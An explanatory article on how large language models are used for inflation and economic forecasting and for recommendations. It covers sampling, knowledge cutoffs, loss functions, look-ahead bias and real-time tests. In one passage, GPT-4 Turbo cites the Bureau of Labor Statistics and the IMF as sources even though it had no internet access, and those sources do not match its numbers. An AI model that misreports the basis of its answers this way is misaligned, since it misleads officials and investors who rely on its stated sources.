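# Large language model forecasts and recommendations in finance and public policy

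## How a model's forecast becomes a decision

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing until it predicts well which words come next, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Investors, banks, central banks and government offices now ask them questions that used to go to economists and statistical models: what inflation will be next year, which of two portfolios to hold, how much to set aside for a public service when nobody knows how many people will need it. For example, *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia* (Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), from Colombia's central bank, describes a system that queries OpenAI's and Google's models every day for inflation forecasts 24 months ahead.

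Some questions put to a model ask for a forecast of what will happen or how probable it is, and others ask for a recommendation on what to do. A recommendation combines a forecast with a judgement of how bad each possible error would be. A model answers both kinds of question in much the same way, with a few sentences and often a single number, and the reader cannot always tell whether that number is a forecast or a recommendation.

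### How a model produces a number

Models read and write in tokens: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Before each new token the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a token *i* with logit *u*ᵢ has the probability

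P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where τ is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a prompt asks for next year's inflation to the nearest per cent, and only "3" and "4" score high enough to matter, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "3" in 73% of draws and "4" in 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and close to zero the program writes "3" practically every time. The 73% is the chance that the program writes "3", which may differ from the chance that inflation will be 3%. A user who wants the second figure has to ask for it, and the answer will also be generated text.

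Repeated queries give a spread of answers, and users have less control over that spread than they once had. Garavito-Acosta and colleagues set the temperature of OpenAI's model to 0 and fixed its random seed, but they claim only better consistency, because identical output is not guaranteed. Users of newer models may not be able to set the temperature at all. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists temperature among the parameters to remove from a request whenever the model reasons, that is, generates intermediate working before it answers.

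An analyst who averages many calls can mostly ignore random variation in a model's answers, but it matters to an official who asks once and quotes the reply. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model produced three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than among the three forecasts for each one. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) compared two runs with identical prompts on a model family that accepts only a temperature of 1. The runs proposed the same shock to a country's growth in 53.9% of 836 matched cases and the same inflation shock in 52.9%. The average gap was under 0.2 percentage points, but the largest gap on inflation was 2.6 points. The portfolio risk figures computed from all the scenarios together hardly changed between runs.

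Many current models can also search the web or run code before they answer, so the number they give may come from a retrieved page or a calculation. In the most elaborate version of the Colombian system, a program first loads the historical series for inflation, growth, the exchange rate and the policy rate, along with a broad set of other indicators. Gemini searches the web for recent developments, and both models receive the same summaries. Each model lists the shocks it has identified and produces the four forecast paths together. Automatic checks test the forecast for economic inconsistencies and can return it for up to four revisions. The system does not estimate a statistical model at any step, and Garavito-Acosta and colleagues describe the paths as judgemental. They have not yet tested the forecasts' accuracy because too few outcomes are available.

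### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or no information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model. For a model released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", though in this case both fall in June. Without a search tool or newer figures in the prompt, a model has little or no information about events after its cutoff.

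A difference of a few months in when a model's training data ends can matter greatly for economic questions. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026), a Bank of England study, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, just before the surge in British inflation. Because the model could not have read about the surge, the researchers could study how it formed expectations from price signals alone.

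A model's published cutoff date is only a rough guide to what it knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) probed models on different versions of the same sources. They found that the effective cutoff, the date to which a model's knowledge of a given source corresponds, often differs greatly from the reported one and varies between sources within one model. A model's knowledge of the news might therefore extend much later than its knowledge of a statistical series. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead tests models with questions about dated events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, but on later events its accuracy fell and it refused to answer more often. The cutoff also matters when testing a model on past events. If the training data already contain the outcome, recall can look like foresight, an error that economists call look-ahead bias.

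### Four uses

The language model in the Colombian system produces the forecast, whereas other researchers use a language model to score texts and a statistical model to make the forecast. *Large language models* (2024), a primer for economists from the Bank for International Settlements, demonstrates the scoring step on more than 60,000 news articles, from which a language model extracts the perceived drivers of the stock market. When a forecast uses such scores, the language model has a narrow role, and an economist can check by ordinary methods whether the scores improve the prediction.

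A model can also recommend an action. Buchanan and Foster had models pick one asset from menus that gave each asset's expected return and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Their introductory example compares a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with 12% and 20%. In other cases, the model makes the transaction itself, without a person reviewing its output. In *Business Arena* (2026), models run businesses in a simulated marketplace and are scored on their final net worth. The randomness of generation matters much more here than in a survey forecast. A firm that gives a model a budget gets only one run, so it can't average over several as a researcher can. Differences among repeated runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average over ten runs, ended one of them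 with less than its starting capital.

### Loss functions

Recommendations and actions need an ingredient that no forecast supplies. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the standard theory. There is a probability distribution *F* over the possible outcomes *Y*, which is the forecast. There is a set of possible actions. And there is a loss function *L*(*a*, *o*), a rule that gives the cost, to a firm or to society, of having taken action *a* when outcome *o* arrives. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss:

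*â* = arg minₐ E_F[*L*(*a*, *Y*)]

Data can improve *F* and can also inform *L*, for example by showing the cost of an empty hospital bed. But how to weigh that cost against turning a patient away is a value judgment.

Even a forecast without a recommendation depends on a loss function once someone reduces it to a single number. A forecaster penalized by squared error should report the mean of the distribution, and one penalized by absolute error should report the median. These can be far apart when the distribution is skewed. Gneiting shows how much the choice of loss function can matter by simulating an asset of very volatile value and three forecasters. A statistician who knows the true process reports the true mean each day, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician easily has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a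 slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast.

Gneiting recommends telling the forecaster in advance either the scoring rule or the exact quantity wanted, such as the mean or a given percentile. A prompt that asks a language model for its "best prediction" specifies neither. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) says the decision-maker should make this choice, which seems right, but a decision-maker who doesn't know there is a choice will leave it to the model.

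### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails pays 50 dollars on average. A person's certainty equivalent for the toss is the sure sum she would find equally attractive. If that sum is 40 dollars, she would give up 10 dollars of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call her risk averse because she prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent is exactly 50 dollars, and a risk-seeking person's is higher. Risk attitude is how much expected gain a person gives up for less uncertainty or demands for more. These people value the toss differently even though they all forecast a one-half chance of heads.

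The choice between the two portfolios similarly depends on the investor's risk aversion. A common textbook rule calculates a portfolio's certainty equivalent, the sure return the investor would value equally, as the expected return minus half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) times a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 2, the safer portfolio is worth a sure return of 4% and the riskier one 8%, so the rule favors the riskier one. With a coefficient of 6, they are worth 2% and 0%, so it favors the safer one. The preference switches at a coefficient of about 4.7. A model's choice between the two therefore implies a coefficient above or below that point, even if nobody gave it one. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse, to differing degrees.

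### The shelter example

A city must decide in autumn how many shelter places to fund for the winter. It forecasts a need for 100 places, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20, so the need will fall between 80 and 120 in about two winters out of three. Suppose each empty place wastes $1,000 and each missing place costs $4,000, including emergency care and the harm to the person left outside.

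The city should fund the 101st place, because the chance that somebody needs it is about one half, so funding it avoids an expected cost of roughly 2,000 dollars and adds an expected waste of about 500. Each further place is less likely to be needed, and the expected saving equals the expected waste when the chance that the place stays empty reaches four fifths, because 0.2 × 4,000 equals 0.8 × 1,000. The city should therefore fund enough places to cover the 80th percentile of need, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at about 117 places.

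Operations researchers call the choice of how much to order under uncertain demand the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many will sell that day. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests models as inventory managers, uses the field's terms: underage cost for each unit short and overage cost for each unit left over. The right quantity to order is the percentile of the demand forecast equal to the underage cost divided by the sum of the two costs.

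| Cost of a missing place against an empty one | Percentile of need to fund | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80th | about 117 |
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 100 |
| 1 to 4 | 20th | about 83 |

Every row uses the same forecast. At the original costs, the expected cost is about $28,000 for 117 places, about $40,000 for 100, and about $79,000 for 83.

Suppose an official asks a model how many places the city will need, and it gives 117 when the expected need is 100. That is too high as a forecast, but it may be an excellent recommendation. It reflects a value judgement that leaving one person without a place is as bad as paying for four empty ones, and the official has not seen that judgement. If she then adds her own safety margin of 17, she will fund 134 places. She can't infer the judgement from the answer, because a model with a forecast of 117 that treated a missing place and an empty one as equally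 bad would have given the same number.

The calculation so far compares only averages. A city that also wants to avoid an unusually expensive winter would go somewhat above 117, because the largest losses come from shortages. With 117 places, a need of 140 costs 92,000 dollars, while a need of 60 costs 57,000. The cost ratio and the risk attitude can both push the number up, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether either did.

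One option is to ask the model for the forecast alone. In *LLM-SAA* (2026), a model estimates only the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand for each of 300 H&M trouser products, and a separate calculation with stated costs determines the order quantity. Anyone who objects to that quantity can check whether they disagree with the demand estimate or the costs.

A model that is told the costs of a decision can still recommend a poor one. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B how much to order of a product that sells for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The best order is 225 at a unit cost of 3 francs and 75 at a unit cost of 9 francs. GPT-4 ordered 182 and 175 on average, so it hardly responded to the change in cost. At the higher cost, an order of 175 loses about 80 francs a round, while an order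 of 75 would earn about 115. Human subjects in an older experiment also drifted towards the middle, ordering 177 and 134. They missed the best order by slightly more than GPT-4 in the first case and by much less in the second. The models still deviated from the best order when the prompt contained the formula for it.

Liu and colleagues blame the models' architecture for the pull to the middle, but an experiment on outputs cannot establish that. The pull was also not uniform, since GPT-4o came very close to the best order when demand followed a skewed distribution. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports the same pull in six models, but those models were playing human participants and may have been imitating them. All of these are older models, and current ones may do better. Still, the result is a warning that a model's recommendation may not fit the loss function it was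 given.

The city can later check whether it needed 100 places, but not whether 117 was the right number to fund, because that depends on what the city thinks it owes to the people who might be left outside. Anyone acting on a model's recommendation needs to know whether the forecast behind it is accurate and whose attitude to risk it reflects.

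## Tests on past data, and why they flatter the models

The quickest way to check whether a language model forecasts well is to ask it to predict something whose outcome is already known. For example, a researcher tells the model that today is 15 February 2020, asks for inflation over the coming year, and compares the answer with the figures that came out later. This is a retrospective test, which economists call a pseudo out-of-sample test. Economists have long tested statistical models in a similar way. They estimate the model on data up to some past month, record its forecast, add a month of data and repeat, so the model never uses data from after the forecast date.

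A language model's developer trains it on text from many years at once, so a researcher who tests it on past data cannot take the later years out. She can only tell the model in the prompt to ignore them.

### Results that raised hopes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis tested PaLM, a Google model of the time, on past inflation because recording new forecasts and waiting for the outcomes would have taken years. They asked PaLM to assume that it was a given date between early 2019 and spring 2023, to use no later information, and to forecast US consumer price inflation for that quarter and the next four. The dates matched the deadlines of the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from economists and financial analysts. The researchers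 averaged 509 replies for each date and horizon.

PaLM's mean squared error over the whole period was 3.02, against 5.70 for the survey. PaLM's forecasts typically missed inflation by about 1.7 percentage points, and the survey's by about 2.4. The table groups the squared errors by the year each forecast was made.

| Year of forecast | Survey | PaLM, default temperature | PaLM, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
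| 2019 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| All | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

Most of PaLM's advantage comes from 2021 and 2022, when inflation surged. The professionals expected inflation to return quickly to the Federal Reserve's 2% target, whereas PaLM's forecasts barely moved back toward it. For much of a surge, a forecast that inflation will stay where it is will beat a forecast that it will fall, so this single episode could have produced the result. The advantage also disappears when PaLM is run at a temperature of 0.

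The 2023 row rests on a single quarter, because the official data available at the time ended with the first quarter of that year. The professionals were almost exactly right for that quarter, while PaLM missed by about 1.7 points. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici had also asked PaLM directly for past inflation figures, and its answers closely matched the official data except for the first quarter of 2023. PaLM therefore did worst, relative to the survey, in the one quarter whose figure it could not reproduce. One quarter is weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if PaLM's forecasts for earlier periods relied on recall.

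The two economists describe their forecasts as "in-sample", meaning that the training data may have included the outcomes, but they argue that PaLM's answers were consistent with the dates it was given. When the prompt set the date as 1 January 2020, PaLM replied that Queen Elizabeth II was alive. Its forecasts as of February 2020 rose gently from 1.7% to 2.1%, with no sign of the pandemic, and those as of May 2020 started at 0.6%. PaLM could also reproduce the true figures on request, yet its forecasts differed from them. These results show that PaLM fitted its answers to the date in the prompt, but training data from after that date could still have moved its forecasts in the right direction.

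In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Lopez-Lira and Tang used news headlines to forecast stock returns. To guard against recall, they used only headlines from after September 2021, when the training data of the early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 companies' financial statements and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. When prompted to reason step by step, the model outperformed human analysts and did about as well as a specialised machine-learning model, according to a summary by Garavito-Acosta and colleagues. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) cites a later study in which small changes to financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance. This casts doubt on such results because it suggests memorisation, but the evidence is not conclusive, since altered statements may also carry less real information.

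Newer models have done well too. Giannellis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on forecasting inflation one month ahead in the United States and the euro area after the pandemic. According to a summary by Garavito-Acosta and colleagues, the language models generally beat autoregressive and Kalman-filter models, as well as a random walk, which repeats the last figure. They tended to do better right after an inflation release than at the end of the month before it. The task is easy, however. Annual inflation covers twelve monthly price changes, and a forecaster who has just seen the latest release already knows eleven of the twelve that will make up the next figure. A random walk doesn't use that information, so beating it takes little foresight.

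Argentina was a harder case. Gonzalez (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on forecast dates from January 2023 to August 2024, and the model roughly matched the central bank's survey of market analysts while monthly inflation was moderate. When inflation rose sharply, the model got the direction right but underestimated the peaks by a wide margin, and by more than the analysts did.

### Look-ahead bias

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu work through a case in which a researcher wants to know how a model would have judged the American housing market in 2007. She needs a model trained only on text up to 2007, but the one she has was also trained on text about the crash of 2008. She gives it a newspaper article from 2007, which contains nothing from later years, and asks whether the tone is optimistic. The model she needs might have answered yes. The one she has may answer no, because its training has linked talk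 of rising house prices with disaster. She then checks the answer against what happened and credits the model with foresight, when its answer reflected what it had learned about the crash in training.

In their notation, the researcher wants the answer of a model with parameters θₜ, trained on information up to date *t*, but observes the answer of a model with parameters θ, trained on everything. Look-ahead bias is present whenever the two answers differ. They will normally agree for a task such as extracting a company's name from a document, but they may differ for a forecast. They may also differ when the model is asked to list the "risks" in an old earnings call, because later events determine which risks now look important.

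Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, set out the condition under which a test of prediction is valid. There must be no training leakage, meaning that the cases used to score the model must not overlap with its training data. If the condition holds, researchers can use the average error in their sample to estimate the error on new cases. They can rely only on what they can guarantee about the training data, and when the developer of a commercial model keeps that data secret, they can often guarantee little more than that it ends before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider this condition too narrow, because a model that never saw a particular article from 2007 may still have learned what happened afterwards.

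They also tested how much GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, had memorised by asking it for economic figures by name and date, with no other information. From 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for US unemployment and 0.04 for inflation. In the 17 months after the cutoff, the errors were 0.26 and 0.38. For the closing level of the S&P 500 share index, its average error was 0.61% over 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and about 17% after it. When they showed it front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without a date, it named the right month and year for 90% of days before the cutoff and 21% after.

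Over the last ten years before the cutoff, the model's average error in recalling month-end share prices was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. Memory therefore helps the model most in retrospective stock-picking tests that cover big companies and recent years, which are also the obvious choice for a demonstration.

#### Why telling the model to forget does not work

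To keep a model from using what it knows about later events, researchers usually tell it not to in the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for American economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They first put the instruction only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing directions and comes before the user's question. The model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, but in only 40% of the few quarters after its real training cutoff. When the instruction was in the user's message as well, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and got 69% of the rest right.

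The placement of the instruction therefore mattered a great deal for growth, but for share prices an instruction in the user's message did little to stop the model from using later knowledge. When the researchers asked for each day's S&P 500 level and told the model to use no knowledge from after the previous day, its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction.

Even when a model seems to obey an instruction to ignore later events, a correct forecast could reflect skill or recall, and a wrong one could be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot separate these explanations, however the prompt is worded. The same holds for a model fine-tuned to forget, unless an examiner can inspect its internals and confirm that the knowledge is gone. The proof does not rule out other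 kinds of evidence, but it removes the support that Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici drew from PaLM's period-appropriate answers.

Such an answer can look convincing. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, the American interest rate, growth and inflation figures for May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. It forecast 5%, which was the actual rate in May 2006, and based its explanation on how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s. The explanation is sensible, but readers can't tell from it whether the model used that reasoning to reach 5%.

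Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at the Bank of Russia, devised a test that needs no access to the training data. They send the model two versions of a prompt, with the same statistics and the same instruction to ignore later knowledge, but the second version gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that used only the permitted information should give the same spread of forecasts both times. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test, which covered interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt.

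A model could also fail because it reacts to the year it is given. To check this, the two economists compared forecasts for different dates beyond the models' knowledge, up to 2035. With a few exceptions, these forecasts differed much less from each other than the forecasts for real and fake dates did. That makes look-ahead bias the likelier explanation, though the economists do not call it proven.

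They describe a second distortion, context bias. A model answering a question about 2015 has been trained on speeches, policy documents and commentary from that year, even if the prompt supplies only three numbers. It has no such background for a question about next month. A retrospective test can therefore overstate a model's future accuracy even when the model has no access to the outcome.

Statistical offices revise economic statistics after first publishing them, so a forecaster at the time had only the first estimate. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested what models can recall of American data and found that they knew some recent statistics precisely but older ones less well. Some of their errors mixed first releases with later revisions, and others mixed figures from neighbouring periods. Models could often recall when a particular statistic came out, but across many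 statistics, a model was likely on any given day to treat at least one unpublished figure as already available. Even a model following an instruction to ignore later data would therefore misjudge which figures had been published.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to replace company names, dates and numbers in a text with neutral placeholders, to keep the model from recognizing what the text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this to the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to name the company. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and it was right for 66% of calls by large firms and 31% of calls by small ones. It did less well with short texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest firms, it named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

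Masking can reduce the bias, at least in short texts, but it also removes information that a real forecaster would use. Removing names sometimes improves a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite work in which masked headlines gave better results than the originals within the training period, apparently because general knowledge about a company interfered with the model's analysis of the news. Since recall does not always help a model, the size of the bias in any one study is hard to guess. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) therefore offers a way to diagnose the bias but does not try to remove it.

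The reliable remedy is to test only on events after the model's training data end, but researchers must then wait for enough events to accumulate. For GPT-4o, Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of inflation figures after the cutoff and six quarters of growth figures. Coin tosses would get the direction right in at least five of six quarters about 11% of the time. Researchers sometimes report a long retrospective test and add a short one from after the cutoff to show that accuracy held up. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this comparison is too weak to detect even a large contribution from memory. If the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main result.

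Researchers can get a longer window after a model's training cutoff by using an older model. Anesti and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study of the British inflation surge. They gave the model the price information and demographic characteristics of respondents to the Bank of England's household survey and compared its answers with the respondents' answers. The study came out in June 2026, nearly five years after the model's cutoff, and its findings may not hold for the models people use now.

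The researcher also has to know when the window begins. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer a model's release date to its stated cutoff because they consider the cutoff too vague. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) estimates the boundary directly, using 2,226 dated facts, mostly economic statistics and share prices. It then compares the result with the vendor's stated date and the model's self-reported one.

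A clean test can make a big difference. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to standard benchmarks in retrospective tests but largely inaccurate and stale in real time.

The last remedy is to train a model only on text from before the period it forecasts. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) trained a sequence of models, each on text up to a particular year, so a forecast for 2008 can come from a model whose training text ends in 2007. This removes look-ahead bias, provided that the training texts are dated correctly. But training is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that all the date-restricted models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than current commercial ones. Researchers can use these smaller models to test whether old news contained a usable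 signal, but not to measure how well GPT-5 would have forecast in 2008.

### Thousands of personas, nearly one answer

A panel of simulated experts might forecast more reliably than a single prompt, as panels of human forecasters often do better than individuals. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested this at the Bank of Italy in *Prompting for Policy*. From a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of imaginary people, they selected 2,368 that combined an interest in the euro area, knowledge of monetary policy and a neutral tone. They prompted GPT-4o with each persona to answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to mid-2025. The questions covered inflation, core inflation (which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco), growth and unemployment. Each prompt included the central bank's latest press release and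 a summary of current data. For comparison, they also ran the same prompts without a persona, 100 times per round.

The personas made no measurable difference. Average error with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.31). But Hansen and colleagues (2025) had reported that accuracy for the American survey fell when they removed the personas. Their personas drew on the education and employers of the survey's actual participants, which may explain the different result.

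The model's overall accuracy was close to the human panel's. For the years up to 2023, the median persona missed next year's inflation by 0.95 points on average and the median human by 1.00. The model did better on growth two years ahead (0.60 against 0.90) and worse on current-year unemployment (0.20 against 0.10). A model that recalled the answers would be unlikely to miss inflation by almost a full point, so the model evidently does not use memorised figures in every forecast. But the prompts also contained past medians of the human survey, and a model that stayed close to those would match the humans without any forecasting skill.

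Only six rounds fell after GPT-4o's cutoff. In those rounds, the humans' average error on current-year inflation was 0.01 points against the model's 0.10, but the model did better on inflation for the following year (0.13 against 0.19). Iadisernia and Camassa mark every difference in how often each side won as significant at the 1% level, but they also say the sample is too small to separate real differences from noise. Six rounds alone could not reach the 1% level, since even six wins out of six would happen by luck 1.6% of the time.

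The clearest finding is that the personas disagreed far less than the human forecasters. For next year's inflation, the human forecasts in a typical round had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.04 for the personas. The middle half of the human forecasts spanned 0.3 points, while the middle half of the personas' forecasts had no spread, so at least 1,184 personas gave the same number. The selection had removed opinionated personas, and keeping them might have widened the spread. Still, the human panel worked from the same public data and disagreed about six times as much. A central bank that treats disagreement among forecasters as a sign of uncertainty would learn almost nothing from the spread of these simulated forecasts, and could easily mistake their agreement for confidence.

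## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

In a real-time test, the researcher records the model's forecast before the official figure comes out and scores it afterward, so the model cannot be recalling the answer. Alam and colleagues tested forecasts of US inflation this way. They also asked the same model the same question about past dates, which makes it possible to measure how much the retrospective test overstated its accuracy.

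### One question, asked every hour

From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, a program sent the same prompt every hour to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest model when the researchers set up the experiment in April 2024. The prompt gave the date and time and asked for annual consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. In its first reply, the model forecast inflation of 2.9% for May 2024, falling to 2.3% for May 2025. In October 2025 the researchers ran the prompt again for dates from January 2019 to April 2024. Both versions included an instruction to use only information available on the stated date, but only the retrospective version relied on the model following it to exclude later information.

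They averaged each month's answers for that month and compared them with the official figure. As a benchmark they took the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily nowcast, an estimate of the current month's inflation made before publication, and averaged it the same way. Write *y*ₜ for actual inflation in month *t*, *ŷ*ₜ for the averaged forecast and *T* for the number of months. The first error measure is mean squared error:

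MSE = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ)²

The second is mean directional error, the share of months in which the forecast and actual inflation moved in different directions from the month before:

MDE = (1/*T*) Σₜ **1**[sign(*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁) ≠ sign(*ŷ*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ₋₁)]

Here **1**[·] equals 1 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree. OpenAI has given two cutoffs for this model, April 2023 and 1 December 2023. The researchers used the earlier one to split the retrospective period.

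| | Retrospective, before cutoff (Jan 2019–Apr 2023) | Retrospective, after cutoff (May 2023–Apr 2024) | Real time (May 2024–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| MSE, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| MDE, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.240 | 0.667 | 0.538 |
| MDE, Cleveland Fed | 0.180 | 0.083 | 0.154 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The model's squared error was lowest in real time, but inflation was also much calmer then, and the Cleveland Fed's error fell further. The ratio of the two errors is therefore a better guide. Before the cutoff, a period that included a pandemic and the largest inflation surge in decades, the model's squared error was about twice the Cleveland Fed's. In real time it was seven times as large, and the model got the direction wrong slightly more than half the time.

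The middle column is the most informative because the method was still retrospective and the prompt was the same, but the training data held few or none of the outcomes. The model's relative accuracy collapsed. The researchers also found a more direct sign of recall. When asked as of May 2021 to forecast inflation in May 2022, the model answered 8.6% in 17.5% of its forecasts, close to the actual figure of 8.53%, even though inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

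The longer forecasts barely responded to new data. In the real-time period, the twelve-month paths started at around the same level and ran roughly parallel, whichever month the model produced them in. Each path looked sensible on its own, with inflation easing towards target. The model listed the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the International Monetary Fund as sources, but it had no internet access, and the sources it listed had no significant correlation with the numbers it gave.

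That lack of access limits what the study can establish. It tested one model from 2024, the prompt contained no recent inflation figures, and the model's training data were about two years old by the end of the experiment. Some of the failure was therefore due to missing information. When the researchers added the top ten Bing results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate, though the researchers give no figures for this.

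### Newer models with a search tool

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the web access that GPT-4 Turbo lacked. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced hourly nowcasts of sixteen American indicators, covering November 2025 to March 2026. The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists, which is hard to beat.

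The researchers combined sixteen indicators into one score by weighting each according to its effect on share prices. For every release, they multiplied the gap between the model's nowcast and the consensus by the stock market's historical response to a surprise of that size. This gave a predicted return for the 35 minutes around the announcement. SS_model is the sum of squared errors in these predictions. SS_cons is the same sum for the prediction implied by the consensus, which is no movement.

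Score = (SS_cons − SS_model) / (SS_cons + SS_model)

GPT-5 scored +0.004, meaning its squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, in practice a tie. The other three models scored below zero. The models tended to beat the consensus on production and housing and lose to it on prices. Consumer prices, retail sales and the separate price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In a simulated betting test on consumer price inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the consensus finished ahead of all four models. Even with search, the models were weak at forecasting inflation, the figure people most often ask about.

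GPT-5 did respond to news, however. Its estimate of March 2026 inflation stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, then rose to about 3% within hours. That day, a government report showed a larger than expected fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that flagged inflation risks. After that, the estimate stayed close to the figure that was eventually published.

In a follow-up in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt did worse than the consensus. It scored −0.080, with a squared error about 17% higher. On a common scale, the surprises it predicted averaged 0.97, while those that occurred averaged 0.62, and it got the direction right in only 38% of releases. Zhao and colleagues then had the same model work as a team, with one instance researching and another verifying. The team predicted much smaller surprises (0.26 on average), got the direction right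 54% of the time and scored +0.020. Repeating the consensus would have scored zero, so staying closer to it could by itself account for most of the improvement.

### The Colombian experiment

Garavito-Acosta and colleagues vary the information a model receives, in six steps, to see what each addition does to a forecast of Colombian inflation.

| Step | Information given to the model | What it forecasts |
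|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inflation figures it finds by web search | Inflation |
| 1 | The historical inflation series, with no web access | Inflation |
| 2 | Historical series for inflation, the exchange rate, the policy rate and growth | All four |
| 3 | Step 2 plus indicators of expectations, demand, costs and foreign prices | All four |
| 4 | Step 3 plus assumptions about the future and economic rules linking the four | All four |
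| 5 | Historical data, indicators and rules, plus current news from web search | All four |

Gemini 2.5 Pro runs every step. GPT-4o runs Steps 0 to 4 and GPT-4.1 runs Step 5, so a change in the OpenAI forecasts at Step 5 could come from the news or from the different model. The real-time forecasts began between 13 February and 28 April 2026, depending on the step and the model.

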